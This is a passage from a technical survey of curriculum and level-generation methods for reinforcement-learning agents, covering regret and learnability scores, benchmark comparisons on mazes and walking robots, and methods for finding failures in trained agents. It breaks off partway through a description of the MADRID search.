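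Minimax regret does not depend on these frequencies. If the agent chooses the apple with probability a, its regret is 3(1 − a) on apple levels and 10a on banana levels. Its maximum regret is lowest when the two are equal, at a = 3/13. That policy earns about 2.79 on average under the true frequencies, 7% less than always choosing the banana.

Actual training went much worse, because the generator kept switching between the fruits. Whenever the agent favoured one, regret rose on levels where the other was correct. The agent also had to pass through up to eight rooms with locked doors to reach the fruit. Domain randomization used the true frequencies but did not start the agent on easier levels, and its average return levelled off at about 1. Robust PLR did even worse. Jiang and colleagues then drew the correct fruit at the true frequency and let robust PLR select only the rooms. That agent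 learned to choose the banana whenever it solved a level, and it could handle more rooms.

This simple correction has a drawback on the icy road. If the generator cannot make ice more common, the car gets little practice on it. Their method SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the curator select icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step of a replayed level, it does the following:

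1. It counts the icy and dry tiles that the car has crossed and combines the counts with the true distribution of ice to estimate how icy the track is.
2. A second simulator copies the car's physical state and redraws the ice on the tiles ahead according to this estimate.
3. The second simulator applies the agent's action, and the agent trains on the resulting reward and next state.

In the experiment, about 6% of tiles are icy on average. If the car has crossed ten tiles and five were icy, the estimated share of icy tiles on the rest of the track rises to about 23%. The agent thus practises in unusual situations but learns the actions that are best at the true frequency of ice. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the policy is near-optimal under the true frequencies in the situations that arise on every level, including rare ones. Training on the true distribution alone guarantees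 near-optimal performance only on average.

Tests of the method used copies of Formula 1 circuits with invisible ice that removed all friction. The table shows average returns over ten training runs.

| Share of icy tiles | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, ice at true frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
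| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR lost almost no performance under the true distribution and did better on icy tracks, with statistically significant gains at 40% ice and above. Robust PLR trained its agent on less ice than domain randomization did, probably because a dry track allows a higher return and so a larger regret. This distorted the training distribution in the opposite direction from the overcautious car example.

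SAMPLR needs a simulator that can be reset to any state and knowledge of the true frequencies, for instance from weather records. The experiment used an exact estimate of the ice and a perfect second simulator, so it did not test how errors in either would affect the method. The curator must also select every condition at least sometimes. Beukman and colleagues point out that this requirement is not met when a generator produces only levels with irreducible regret.

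Hidden features also complicate testing. Exact regret compares the car with a driver who knows where every patch of ice is. A car travelling at the best speed for rarely icy roads will occasionally skid on an icy track, and its regret there will be high, although no driver with the same information would have chosen a better speed. To decide whether such a failure was avoidable, developers have to compare the agent with the best policy that sees only what the agent sees, over the range of levels it might be in.

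### Regret against wrong goals

The strongest recent evidence for regret comes from environments where the agent sees the whole level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns the wrong goal because it coincided with the right one in training. For example, a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze may learn to run to that corner. If the cheese is later somewhere else, the mouse still navigates skilfully, but to the top-left corner.

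The paper calls a level distinguishing if a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can do badly there on the right one. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, and it could easily stop at one this close to the best. More generally, the paper's first theorem shows that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy that training could accept pursues the wrong goal in use. The theorem does not show that this outcome is likely.

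The other theorem concerns minimax regret. When the agent sees the whole level, one policy can be optimal on every level, so W is 0. A policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum then has a regret of at most ε on every level, so its average return is within ε of the best for any mixture of levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best for every mixture is within ε of the minimax regret optimum.

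The result is weaker if part of the level is hidden. The possible loss grows by the difference between W and the irreducible regret of the levels met in use. In the T-maze example, W is 1 and the irreducible regret of ordinary mazes is 0. The agent could therefore lose up to 1 + ε in mazes where it can earn at most 0.9, so the result guarantees nothing there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues as a remedy. The theorem also assumes that the generator can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on them, but designers may well get the reward wrong in these unusual cases.

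The experiments used three kinds of maze and varied the share of distinguishing levels in the random supply from 0.001% to 10%. The last column of the table gives the approximate share needed for domain randomization to teach the right goal.

| Environment | Right goal | Wrong goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
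| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the wrong goal in distinguishing ones, so they had learned to pursue the wrong goal. In Cheese in the Corner, robust PLR and ACCEL taught the right goal with a 1% share of distinguishing levels, whether they used exact regret or estimated it from the agent's best past return. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, because it fills its buffer with edited copies of the few distinguishing levels it finds.

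The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run, but extra training did not close the gap for domain randomization. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization was still less robust at the lowest shares after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million. The agent's input exaggerated this contrast by showing the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When each appeared once, even domain randomization was fairly robust.

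Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried worst-case selection, which favors levels where the agent gets low returns. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in its buffer were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of random levels with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels. The regret-based methods quickly removed levels where the mouse could not reach the cheese. This is direct evidence that, for the same agent and mazes, selecting for low returns produces mostly impossible levels, while selecting for regret reveals failures the agent could have avoided.

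The regret-based methods failed in some cases too. Robust PLR can replay only levels it has already drawn, so it taught the wrong goal when distinguishing levels were very rare. When the random supply contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. In tests with the cheese at each of 122 positions in one maze, some of the trained agents failed to reach it at certain positions.

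In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels have many keys and few chests, so the agent seldom gets a high return by chance. Its best past return was therefore far below the maximum possible, and the estimate missed regret that was included in the exact calculation.

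## Whether the regret scores in use measure regret, 2024 to 2026

Where researchers cannot compute exact regret, PLR and ACCEL estimate it with MaxMC or positive value loss. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that, in a robot simulator, both scores track the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so they favour levels the agent can already solve. The score they proposed instead, learnability, produced more robust agents, but it is less useful for testing because it is zero for every level the agent always fails.

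### What MaxMC and positive value loss select

In the JaxNav simulator, a wheeled robot must reach a goal on an 11-by-11-metre map without hitting a wall. It senses obstacles up to six metres away with laser beams and controls its speed and turning continuously. With four robots on one map, none of the established methods beat domain randomization, so Rutherford and colleagues examined how those methods choose levels.

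They took the best policy that PLR had trained using MaxMC and ran it on random levels. They collected 2,500 of these levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate, from almost never solved to almost always solved. They then ran the policy again on each collected level, in ten parallel copies, and computed the scores.

On a solvable level, regret falls as the agent's success rate rises, so a good estimate of regret should fall too. MaxMC rose slightly instead. Positive value loss was somewhat higher on levels the agent solved only some of the time, but it varied so much that many levels it always solved scored just as high.

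Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's value estimates cause the problem. A robot that sees only nearby obstacles cannot predict its return accurately, and both scores depend on that prediction. This could push MaxMC in the wrong direction. In a simplified example, the robot always earns 4 on a level but predicts 3 because it cannot see how close the goal is, so MaxMC is 1 although the regret is 0. On levels the robot has never solved, MaxMC stays low, as it did for the long maze.

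The same pattern appeared in the levels each method stored. The table gives averages over training from three runs. Learnability, defined below, is at most 0.25.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
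| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Selected for learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The agent already solved most of the levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers. Their mean success was higher than the random sample's, which may partly be a good sign, because rejecting unsolvable levels also raises the average. But the stored levels were hardly more learnable than random ones, and the 50 highest-scoring levels were no better.

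### Learnability and how an agent trains on it

Learnability is the agent's success rate on a level multiplied by its failure rate:

$$\text{Learnability} = p\,(1-p)$$

A level's learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. It is 0 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. The formula is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and computing it requires no value estimates. Rutherford and colleagues interpret p as the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p as the room for improvement. They took the formula from earlier work by Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues, who proved for two simple learning problems that training on the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

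The training method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a large number of random levels: 5,000 in JaxNav and 25,000 in mazes.
2. Run the current agent on each for 2,000 time steps, without learning, and record its success rate.
3. Keep the levels with the highest learnability: 100 in JaxNav and 1,000 in mazes.
4. Train for 50 rounds in JaxNav or 100 in mazes, then return to the first step. In JaxNav, all training levels come from the selected set. In mazes, half of them are new random levels.

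Because SFL measures success afresh each time, its scores are less likely to go out of date than PLR's, but this takes a great deal of play from which the agent learns nothing. The extra play added little time in the experiments because the simulators run thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor. In mazes, selecting levels took 2.2 seconds of a 37.9-second cycle. A JaxNav run took about 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with ACCEL and 84 with robust PLR. SFL would take much longer with a slow simulator.

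Rutherford and colleagues also tried learnability as the score inside PLR and ACCEL. Both methods did better with it than with MaxMC, which supports the view that the scores were limiting these methods' performance. SFL with learnability still did best.

Giving a score of zero to levels that the agent always or never solves matters more than the exact shape of the formula. One variant gave the same score to every level that the agent solved sometimes but not always. It did worse than p(1 − p) but still beat the established methods in JaxNav and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules and goals change from level to level. When Rutherford and colleagues moved the peak of the formula in JaxNav, a peak at 60% success worked best and a peak at 99% worked badly.

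Learnability can be misleading when results depend on luck. The level whose goal opens in only half of all episodes, for which PAIRED's estimate was also wrong, still has the maximum learnability of 0.25 when the agent is perfect. The two identical-looking T-mazes also score 0.25 for an agent that turns at random, because it solves each of them half the time. Rutherford and colleagues restrict SFL to deterministic environments with two outcomes, success and failure. This excludes the random goal but not the T-mazes, where the uncertainty comes from what the agent cannot see.

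### Testing agents on their own worst levels

Most earlier papers tested agents on a small set of hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues object that such a set is arbitrary and does not test the main promise of these methods, which is robustness on the worst solvable levels. Their alternative borrows conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure of average performance in the worst cases:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels in which the goal is reachable.
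2. Run the trained agent ten times on each.
3. Pick out the α% of levels where it did worst, for example the worst 1%.
4. Run the agent again on those levels and report its average success rate.

Each agent therefore faces its own worst levels. The last step needs fresh attempts because some levels look bad only through bad luck. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) illustrate how much luck can distort the scores with 2,000 simulated levels on which an agent always has a 50% chance of success. After four attempts per level, the average success rate on the quarter that look worst is 19%. Choosing the levels with one set of attempts and scoring them with another gives 49%, close to the true 50%.

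The new test showed differences between methods that average scores did not. In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the full 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst levels, across a wide range of fractions counted as worst. In mazes, most methods performed about equally on the hand-designed set, but SFL was clearly ahead on the worst levels. Its lead disappeared when mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60. SFL also beat domain randomization and PLR in XLand-Minigrid, with PLR given the same computing time.

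The comparison seems reasonably fair to the older methods. Rutherford and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm's settings for domain randomization and then used them for every method. In JaxNav, they used 60 runs to tune SFL's own settings, compared with 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL.

When used to search for failures, the CVaR test avoids the most obvious false alarms by checking that the goal is reachable. But even if a route exists, it may be that no agent with a limited view can find it in time. The test also covers only randomly sampled mazes, so an agent could fail in every maze like Four Rooms and still score well.

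### Failure rate with and without a solvability check

One experiment in *No Regrets* is relevant to generators that seek out failure. Rutherford and colleagues tested a version of SFL, called Perfect Regret, that replaced learnability with the failure rate, 1 − p, and sampled only solvable levels. If some policy can always succeed on a level, the failure rate equals regret, ignoring differences in speed. In JaxNav with one robot, Perfect Regret was the only method to match SFL on both the worst random levels and the hand-designed ones.

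Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score performed poorly. Unsolvable levels have a failure rate of 1, the highest possible, so the method filled its training set with them. The following table shows these scores for the four example mazes.

| Maze | Success rate | Exact regret | Learnability | Failure rate, all levels | Failure rate, solvable levels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
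| Open room | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long maze | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Walled-off maze | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | excluded |

Without a solvability check, the failure rate ranks the long maze and the walled-off maze joint highest, as a worst-case generator does. Once the check removes unsolvable mazes, the failure rate matches exact regret on every remaining maze. Adding the check therefore turns a worst-case generator into a regret-based one, without an antagonist or value estimates.

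JaxNav's rewards may explain why Perfect Regret trained agents so well even though it prefers levels the agent always fails. The robot earns a little for approaching the goal, so it can learn from a level it has never completed. Another variant of the score gave zero to levels the agent never solved and otherwise favoured those it solved most rarely. It roughly matched learnability in JaxNav but struggled in XLand-Minigrid, which supports this explanation.

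One advantage of learnability for testing is that, in a deterministic environment, a level with a positive score must be solvable, because the agent has solved it at least once. A search for high learnability would therefore return only avoidable failures, as long as the success check worked. It would find levels like the corridor, where the agent is unreliable, but miss the long maze, where the agent always fails. As with MaxMC, this omission does little harm in training but is serious in a search for failures.

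### New scores and a different optimiser

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, kept positive value loss and added two terms to it. They argue that regret depends partly on how well an agent understands what its actions will do, which value estimates alone do not capture. They therefore trained a second network to predict the agent's next observation from its current observation and action, and added the average prediction error to the score:

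$$\text{Estimated regret} = \text{positive value loss} + \alpha \times \text{prediction error}$$

The other term, co-learnability, estimates whether training on one level helps on others. After the agent trains on a level, the method measures how much the estimated regret has fallen on the levels replayed next, and credits the first level with the average drop. The agent trains on several levels at once, so this credit is a rough estimate of each level's contribution. The method is otherwise the same as ACCEL.

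After 10,000 policy updates, agents trained with TRACED solved 70% of 12 unfamiliar mazes on average. This was a 22% relative improvement on ACCEL for about 6% more computing time. Cho and colleagues also tested the terms separately on walking courses, with five runs per version:

| Score | Average return on six test courses |
|---|---|
| ACCEL's positive value loss | 50 |
| With co-learnability | 62 |
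| With prediction error | 78 |
| With both | 90 |

The standard errors are between 11 and 18 points, so only the difference between the top and bottom rows is fairly clear. In mazes the two middle versions came in the opposite order, with co-learnability alone reaching 60% and prediction error alone 50%. The reported improvement implies about 57% for ACCEL, so prediction error alone may not have helped there. When Cho and colleagues made its weight 100 times larger, the success rate dropped to 7%.

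These results show better training, but not that the new score is closer to regret. Cho and colleagues prove that prediction error sets an upper limit on one component of regret, so the error can be large even when there is little or no regret. For example, a walled-off maze with an unfamiliar layout could raise the error although no agent can solve it, and the added terms do not check for a route to the goal.

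Monette and colleagues tested several scores with their method NCC, which adjusts the probability of each level in a list. To use learnability where returns can take many values, they replaced p(1 − p) with

$$\sigma_\lambda \times \mathcal{N}(\mu_\lambda \mid \mu, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\sigma_\lambda$ is the standard deviation of the agent's returns on level λ and $\mu_\lambda$ is their average. The second factor is a bell curve centred on μ, the average over all levels, with variance σ². It lowers the score of levels where the agent does unusually well or badly. Monette and colleagues added it because, in several environments, returns varied widely on levels where the agent did very poorly.

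The best score depended on whether regret could be computed. In mazes, where a program can calculate it exactly, NCC with exact regret did far better than every other method on the CVaR test. In XLand-Minigrid, the only regret estimate available was positive value loss, and NCC beat earlier methods only when it used learnability. In Craftax, a more complex survival game, the generalised form of learnability beat PLR with MaxMC, both in NCC and in SFL. This fits the results of Rutherford and colleagues, in which regret itself worked well but the usual estimates of it did not.

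Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, avoid estimating regret. Their method, SHED, measures the agent on a fixed set of evaluation levels before and after each period of training. The generator's reward is the total improvement, minus a penalty when the gains are uneven. This measures learning directly, but each reward requires a period of training, so they use a generative model to produce extra synthetic experience for the generator. SHED has no direct use in testing, because a frozen agent shows no improvement on any level.

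### Fourteen curricula on five walking robots

Most of these comparisons used mazes, grid worlds and two-dimensional walkers. In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues published a benchmark of four-legged robots in a three-dimensional simulator. It compares 14 training methods on five robots: Wrocław University of Science and Technology's W01-TEK, Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour vB and Boston Dynamics' Spot. It runs each method five times on each robot, for 350 runs in all. Eight parameters describe each terrain, including its slope and the size of its stairs, gaps and blocks. An attempt succeeds if the robot never falls and ends at least a set distance, scaled to the robot's size, from its starting point.

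A difficulty setting d scales the height of any terrain, so terrain keeps its full height at d = 1 and a tenth of it at d = 0.1. Gilewicz and colleagues tested each policy on random terrain at d = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and on a set of regular stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks that no method had trained on. With five robots, these four tests gave 20 comparisons. In each comparison, the top group was the method with the best average and every method not significantly worse.

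Three of the methods are controls that choose levels without using the agent's results. Standard domain randomization draws terrain at full difficulty. An easy version scales the same kind of terrain down to d = 0.1, and a mixed version picks a random d for each level. ACCEL also takes its new levels from the easy generator, so the easy control shows how much an agent gains from easy terrain without any scoring or editing.

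The hand-designed terrain curriculum comes from common practice in legged robotics. Each group of 32 simulated robots keeps one random terrain throughout training and starts at a difficulty d of 0.5 or below. If at least half of the group succeeds, d rises by 0.1. If the robots travel less than half the commanded distance on average, d falls by 0.1. A group that passes the highest difficulty moves to a random difficulty.

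The next table shows eight of the methods. The success rates are for two robots on which the methods differed widely.

| Training method | Top groups, out of 20 | Go1, random terrain at d = 0.25 | Go1, unfamiliar terrain | Barkour, random terrain at d = 0.25 | Barkour, unfamiliar terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain curriculum | 13 | 62% | 46% | 60% | 43% |
| ACCEL | 11 | 54% | 45% | 55% | 38% |
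| Mixed randomization | 7 | 61% | 43% | 36% | 34% |
| Robust PLR, learnability | 5 | 45% | 41% | 31% | 45% |
| Easy randomization | 4 | 62% | 39% | 60% | 28% |
| PAIRED | 1 | 29% | 37% | 23% | 27% |
| Robust PLR, positive value loss | 0 | 46% | 38% | 34% | 37% |
| Domain randomization | 0 | 35% | 30% | 21% | 22% |

PAIRED reached the top group only on Spot, where all 14 methods scored within 3.8 points of each other on random terrain at d = 0.25. The version in which both agents copy each other led all four tests on Spot, but on Go2 it succeeded in only 0.2% of attempts at d = 0.25.

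Easy terrain accounts for much of the benefit on random levels. On Go1 and Barkour, every method in the top group at d = 0.25 used easy or low-difficulty terrain, and easy randomization did at least as well as ACCEL. Ordinary randomization also lost at full difficulty, on the kind of terrain it had trained on. On Go1 it solved 4% of those levels, compared with 13% for easy randomization and 19% for the terrain curriculum. So the advantage of easy terrain isn't fully explained by the d = 0.25 test being more like terrain at d = 0.1 than terrain at full difficulty.

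Choosing levels by the agent's results still seems to help. Robust PLR and ordinary randomization draw from the same full-difficulty terrain, but PLR did significantly better on Go1 and Barkour at d = 0.25, though not on the other three robots. On unfamiliar terrain, ACCEL averaged higher than easy randomization on all five robots and higher than mixed randomization on four. The benchmark does not show whether ACCEL's advantage came from its score or from its edits, which gradually move the agent from easy terrain to harder terrain.

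The terrain curriculum makes a level harder once half of the robots succeed, which keeps training near the success rate where learnability scores are highest. It uses neither regret nor a learned generator, but it depends on a single setting that makes terrain harder, which mazes lack.

Changing the score had no consistent effect. In robust PLR, learnability raised Barkour's success on unfamiliar terrain from 37% to 45% but made little difference at d = 0.25. In a version of ACCEL with larger edits, learnability raised success at d = 0.25 by 8 to 9 points on Go1 and Barkour but lowered it by 7 points on W01-TEK. Gilewicz and colleagues used PLR's buffer instead of regularly choosing a new set of levels from a large random sample, so these results don't test the original SFL.

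Domain randomization did poorly here, but Gilewicz and colleagues point out that *No Regrets* and *JaxUED*, a software library for these methods released by Coward, Beukman and Foerster in 2024, both reported it as a strong baseline in two-dimensional environments. The difference may be due to how many random levels the agent can solve. In the random sample from *No Regrets*, the median success rate was 99%, so training on random levels gave the agent plenty of successes, whereas full-difficulty terrain on Go1 gave it very few. The W01-TEK results also fit this explanation. Agents trained with ordinary randomization solved 36% of the full-difficulty levels there, and at d = 0.25 they were only 7 points behind the best method, compared with 29 points on Go1.

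The rankings have statistical weaknesses. With five runs per method, an erratic method can enter a top group because its results vary too much to show a significant difference. On W01-TEK at d = 0.25, the version of PAIRED with two-way copying averaged 70% and made the top group, while easy randomization averaged 90% and did not. Gilewicz and colleagues did not correct for the large number of comparisons. On Go1 and Barkour, the agents were still improving when training ended, so longer runs could change the order.

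Which method did best also depended on the test. On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the method that did best on random terrain at d = 0.25 was not the best on unfamiliar terrain. On Barkour, easy randomization and the terrain curriculum were almost tied on random terrain, but the curriculum was 15 points ahead on the unfamiliar set.

Gilewicz and colleagues had no program that could determine whether a terrain was passable, so they counted a level as solvable for a robot if any of its 70 trained policies succeeded at least once in four attempts. The 70 policies serve the same purpose as PAIRED's single antagonist. Their averages imply that about 98% of full-difficulty levels passed this check for W01-TEK but only about half for Go2, on terrain scaled to each robot's size. The levels that failed for Go2 may be impossible for it, or they may need a skill that none of its 70 policies learned.

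## Searching for failures in finished agents, 2018 to 2026

Better agents are harder to test. Agents fail often while they are learning, so even random levels expose their weaknesses. A finished agent may fail only once in thousands of episodes, which gives a generator very little to learn from. But a finished policy doesn't change, so testers can run it many times on the same level, compare it with other policies and use its training records.

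Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, explain why random testing takes so many episodes. To be confident that an agent fails less than once in N episodes, a tester needs at least N episodes. If a carmaker decided that one accident caused by its car would outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving, it would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to find out whether the car should be on the road. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid that learned to stand in about 300,000 episodes, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random tester would need more episodes than the agent's training took to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall.

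### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

Early versions of an agent fail much more often than the final one, and Uesato and colleagues assumed that both fail in similar situations. For each training episode, they recorded the starting condition, how far training had progressed and whether the agent failed. They then trained a neural network, the failure predictor, to estimate the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training.

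To test the final agent, the method draws many starting conditions from the environment's usual distribution and runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. If the agent succeeds, the method draws a new batch and repeats the process. A prediction takes very little computation compared with running an episode.

The predictions can be useful even if they are far too high or too low. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g is the difficulty of starting condition x and h is the weakness of agent θ. If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, its episodes provide 1,000 times as many failures for learning g. The final agent's h is still uncertain, but it scales every prediction equally and so doesn't change which start ranks highest. The method breaks down if the final agent fails in ways that earlier versions did not.

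Uesato and colleagues tested five agents in each of two simulators. In one, a car drives on randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, a humanoid starts in a random standing pose and fails if it falls. The table shows the median number of episodes needed, on average, to find one failure.

| Environment | Random testing | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
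| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the predictor cut the median search from 77 hours to 6 minutes, not counting the 70 minutes needed to train it. A simpler method, replaying the starts on which the agent had failed during training, took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found none for one of the five humanoid agents, because an agent can learn to handle those starts and still fail on others.

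The predictor gives high scores to likely failures of any kind, including unavoidable ones. If the humanoid starts in a pose from which no policy could recover, every earlier version will have fallen, and the predictor will rank that pose near the top. Uesato and colleagues show that the fastest way to find a failure is to keep testing the start with the highest probability of failure, and an unrecoverable start is certain to fail. Their tests draw only on the environment's own distribution, where unrecoverable poses must be very rare because the final agent falls only once in 110,000 episodes. Such poses could still account for many of the remaining falls.

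### From failures to a failure rate

The predictor selects hard starts on purpose, so the agent fails much more often in these tests than in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to failures on starts that the tests include too often. The estimated failure rate after n episodes is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is the usual probability of the start used in episode t, $q(x_t)$ is its probability in the tests, and $c_t$ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise.

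Suppose 1% of starts are hard, and the agent fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Its true failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 random episodes would contain about one failure. A tester who runs every hard start but only one in 100 easy starts runs about equal numbers of each and sees about 50 failures in 1,000 episodes. Hard starts make up about 50% of these tests instead of 1%, so each failure has a weight of about 0.02. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1%, the same as the true rate.

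The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as the tests can include every start on which the agent might fail. But a poor predictor makes the estimate noisy. In the example, a single failure on an easy start would have a weight of about 2, enough to triple the estimate. If such failures exist but are very rare, most rounds of testing will miss them and give an estimate that is slightly too low. Uesato and colleagues prove that the noise is smallest when q is proportional to p times the square root of the true probability of failure.

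The experiments measured how many episodes were needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. The predictor reduced this number from 11,000 to 750 for driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. These reductions are smaller than in the search for a single failure because the tests have to cover every common way of failing.

An accurate estimate of the failure rate also helps developers choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. 36 of them never failed during random testing, so the researchers could not use the results to rank those 36. Tests guided by the predictor identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

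They acknowledge that the predictor may overlook some kinds of failure and suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones. If the random tests find several failures, the developer uses the estimate from those tests. Otherwise, the developer uses the estimate from the guided tests. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Searching with a surrogate model

Uesato and colleagues choose, from many random starts, the one that looks most likely to make the agent fail. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, instead change a starting configuration step by step to make failure more likely. Their tool, Indago, also trains a failure predictor on the agent's training episodes, except the earliest ones, in which the agent fails almost everywhere. The predictor serves as a surrogate model, used in place of running the agent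 because it takes less compute.

The recommended version of Indago uses hill climbing, starting from a configuration on which the agent failed during training. Indago calculates which parameter most influences the predicted probability of failure and changes it in the direction that raises the prediction. It keeps the best of several changed copies and repeats this until time runs out. It runs the agent only after this search ends. A genetic version keeps a population of configurations and also combines parts of different ones.

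The experiments covered a car parking among other cars, a walking humanoid and a car on a winding track. Each method produced 100 configurations, and Biagiola and Tonella repeated the process ten times. The table shows the average number of configurations on which the agent failed.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random configurations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of many random configurations | 13 | 1 | 5 |
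| Hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic search | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replayed training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

The second row of the table shows the method of Uesato and colleagues. Biagiola and Tonella report that hill climbing found 50% more failures than this method, although the rounded figures in the table give about 42%, and the two tied on parking. Genetic search found the most failures of the generative methods, but nearly all of its 27 parking failures belonged to one group of similar configurations, while hill climbing's 13 were spread almost evenly over the groups. In driving, genetic search's 42 failures came from varied tracks, but the car's path was similar in most of them. The number of failures can therefore be a poor measure of how much a search reveals about an agent.

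These results came from crude predictors. In parking, only 24% of the episodes that the predictor flagged as failures were failures, and it caught only 17% of all failures. It still helped because a search needs only a rough indication of which changes make failure more likely. Replaying old failures beat both searches at parking but found little with the humanoid, and Biagiola and Tonella recommend using both replay and search.

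When an agent rarely fails in training, the predictor has few failures to learn from. For a second set of agents, the predictor therefore learned from near misses, such as how low the humanoid sank or how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. Hill climbing with this predictor found 3, 12 and 10 failures in the three environments, while replaying training failures found 1, 1 and 2. However, somebody has to decide what counts as a near miss in each environment.

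Biagiola and Tonella also checked whether the failures were avoidable. Their generators follow rules meant to keep every configuration solvable, such as never placing a parked car in the target space. They then resumed training each agent on the configurations it had failed, and in every environment the agent learned to succeed. This is strong evidence that the configurations were solvable, and the check doesn't require a stronger agent or a route-finding program. However, if training had not helped, they could not have told whether a configuration was impossible or the agent needed longer to learn it.

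### Opponents as part of the level

In a competitive game, a level's difficulty depends on the opponent as well as the surroundings. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) extended regret-based training to two-player games by scoring each pair of level and opponent. It regularly saves a frozen copy of the agent as a future opponent and gives each copy its own buffer of high-regret levels. It usually picks the opponent whose buffer contains the highest-regret level and trains the agent against that opponent on levels from the buffer. Because the saved opponents don't change, the scores stay accurate longer than they would if the agent played its current self.

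Choosing the level and the opponent separately can miss the worst combination. In one example with four levels and three opponents, pairing the level and the opponent with the highest average regret gives a regret of 0.4. Another pair gives 0.6, although neither its level nor its opponent has the highest average.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in a laser-tag game on a grid and in two-car races. According to Samvelyan's thesis, MAESTRO estimated regret with MaxMC in laser tag, where rewards are rare, and with positive value loss in the races, where they are frequent. On new levels, its agents did better than those trained with six combinations of earlier methods for choosing levels and opponents. They also beat specialists trained for the same number of updates on the test level alone.

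### MADRID and the football agent

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) presented MADRID, a method that searches for positions in which a finished agent plays badly. They applied it to TiZero, an agent that plays 11-a-side football in a simulator. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin. It controls the ten outfield players, and the simulator's built-in program controls the goalkeeper.

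A level is a starting position, given by the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. Play stops after 128 time steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match, or when either side scores. MADRID compares TiZero with 51 reference policies: the simulator's easy, medium and hard bots, and 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training.

The method stores levels in an archive, which divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball. For each reference policy, a cell holds at most one level, so the full archive has room for 8,160. The search works as follows:

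1. It fills some cells with random positions and estimates TiZero's regret on each.
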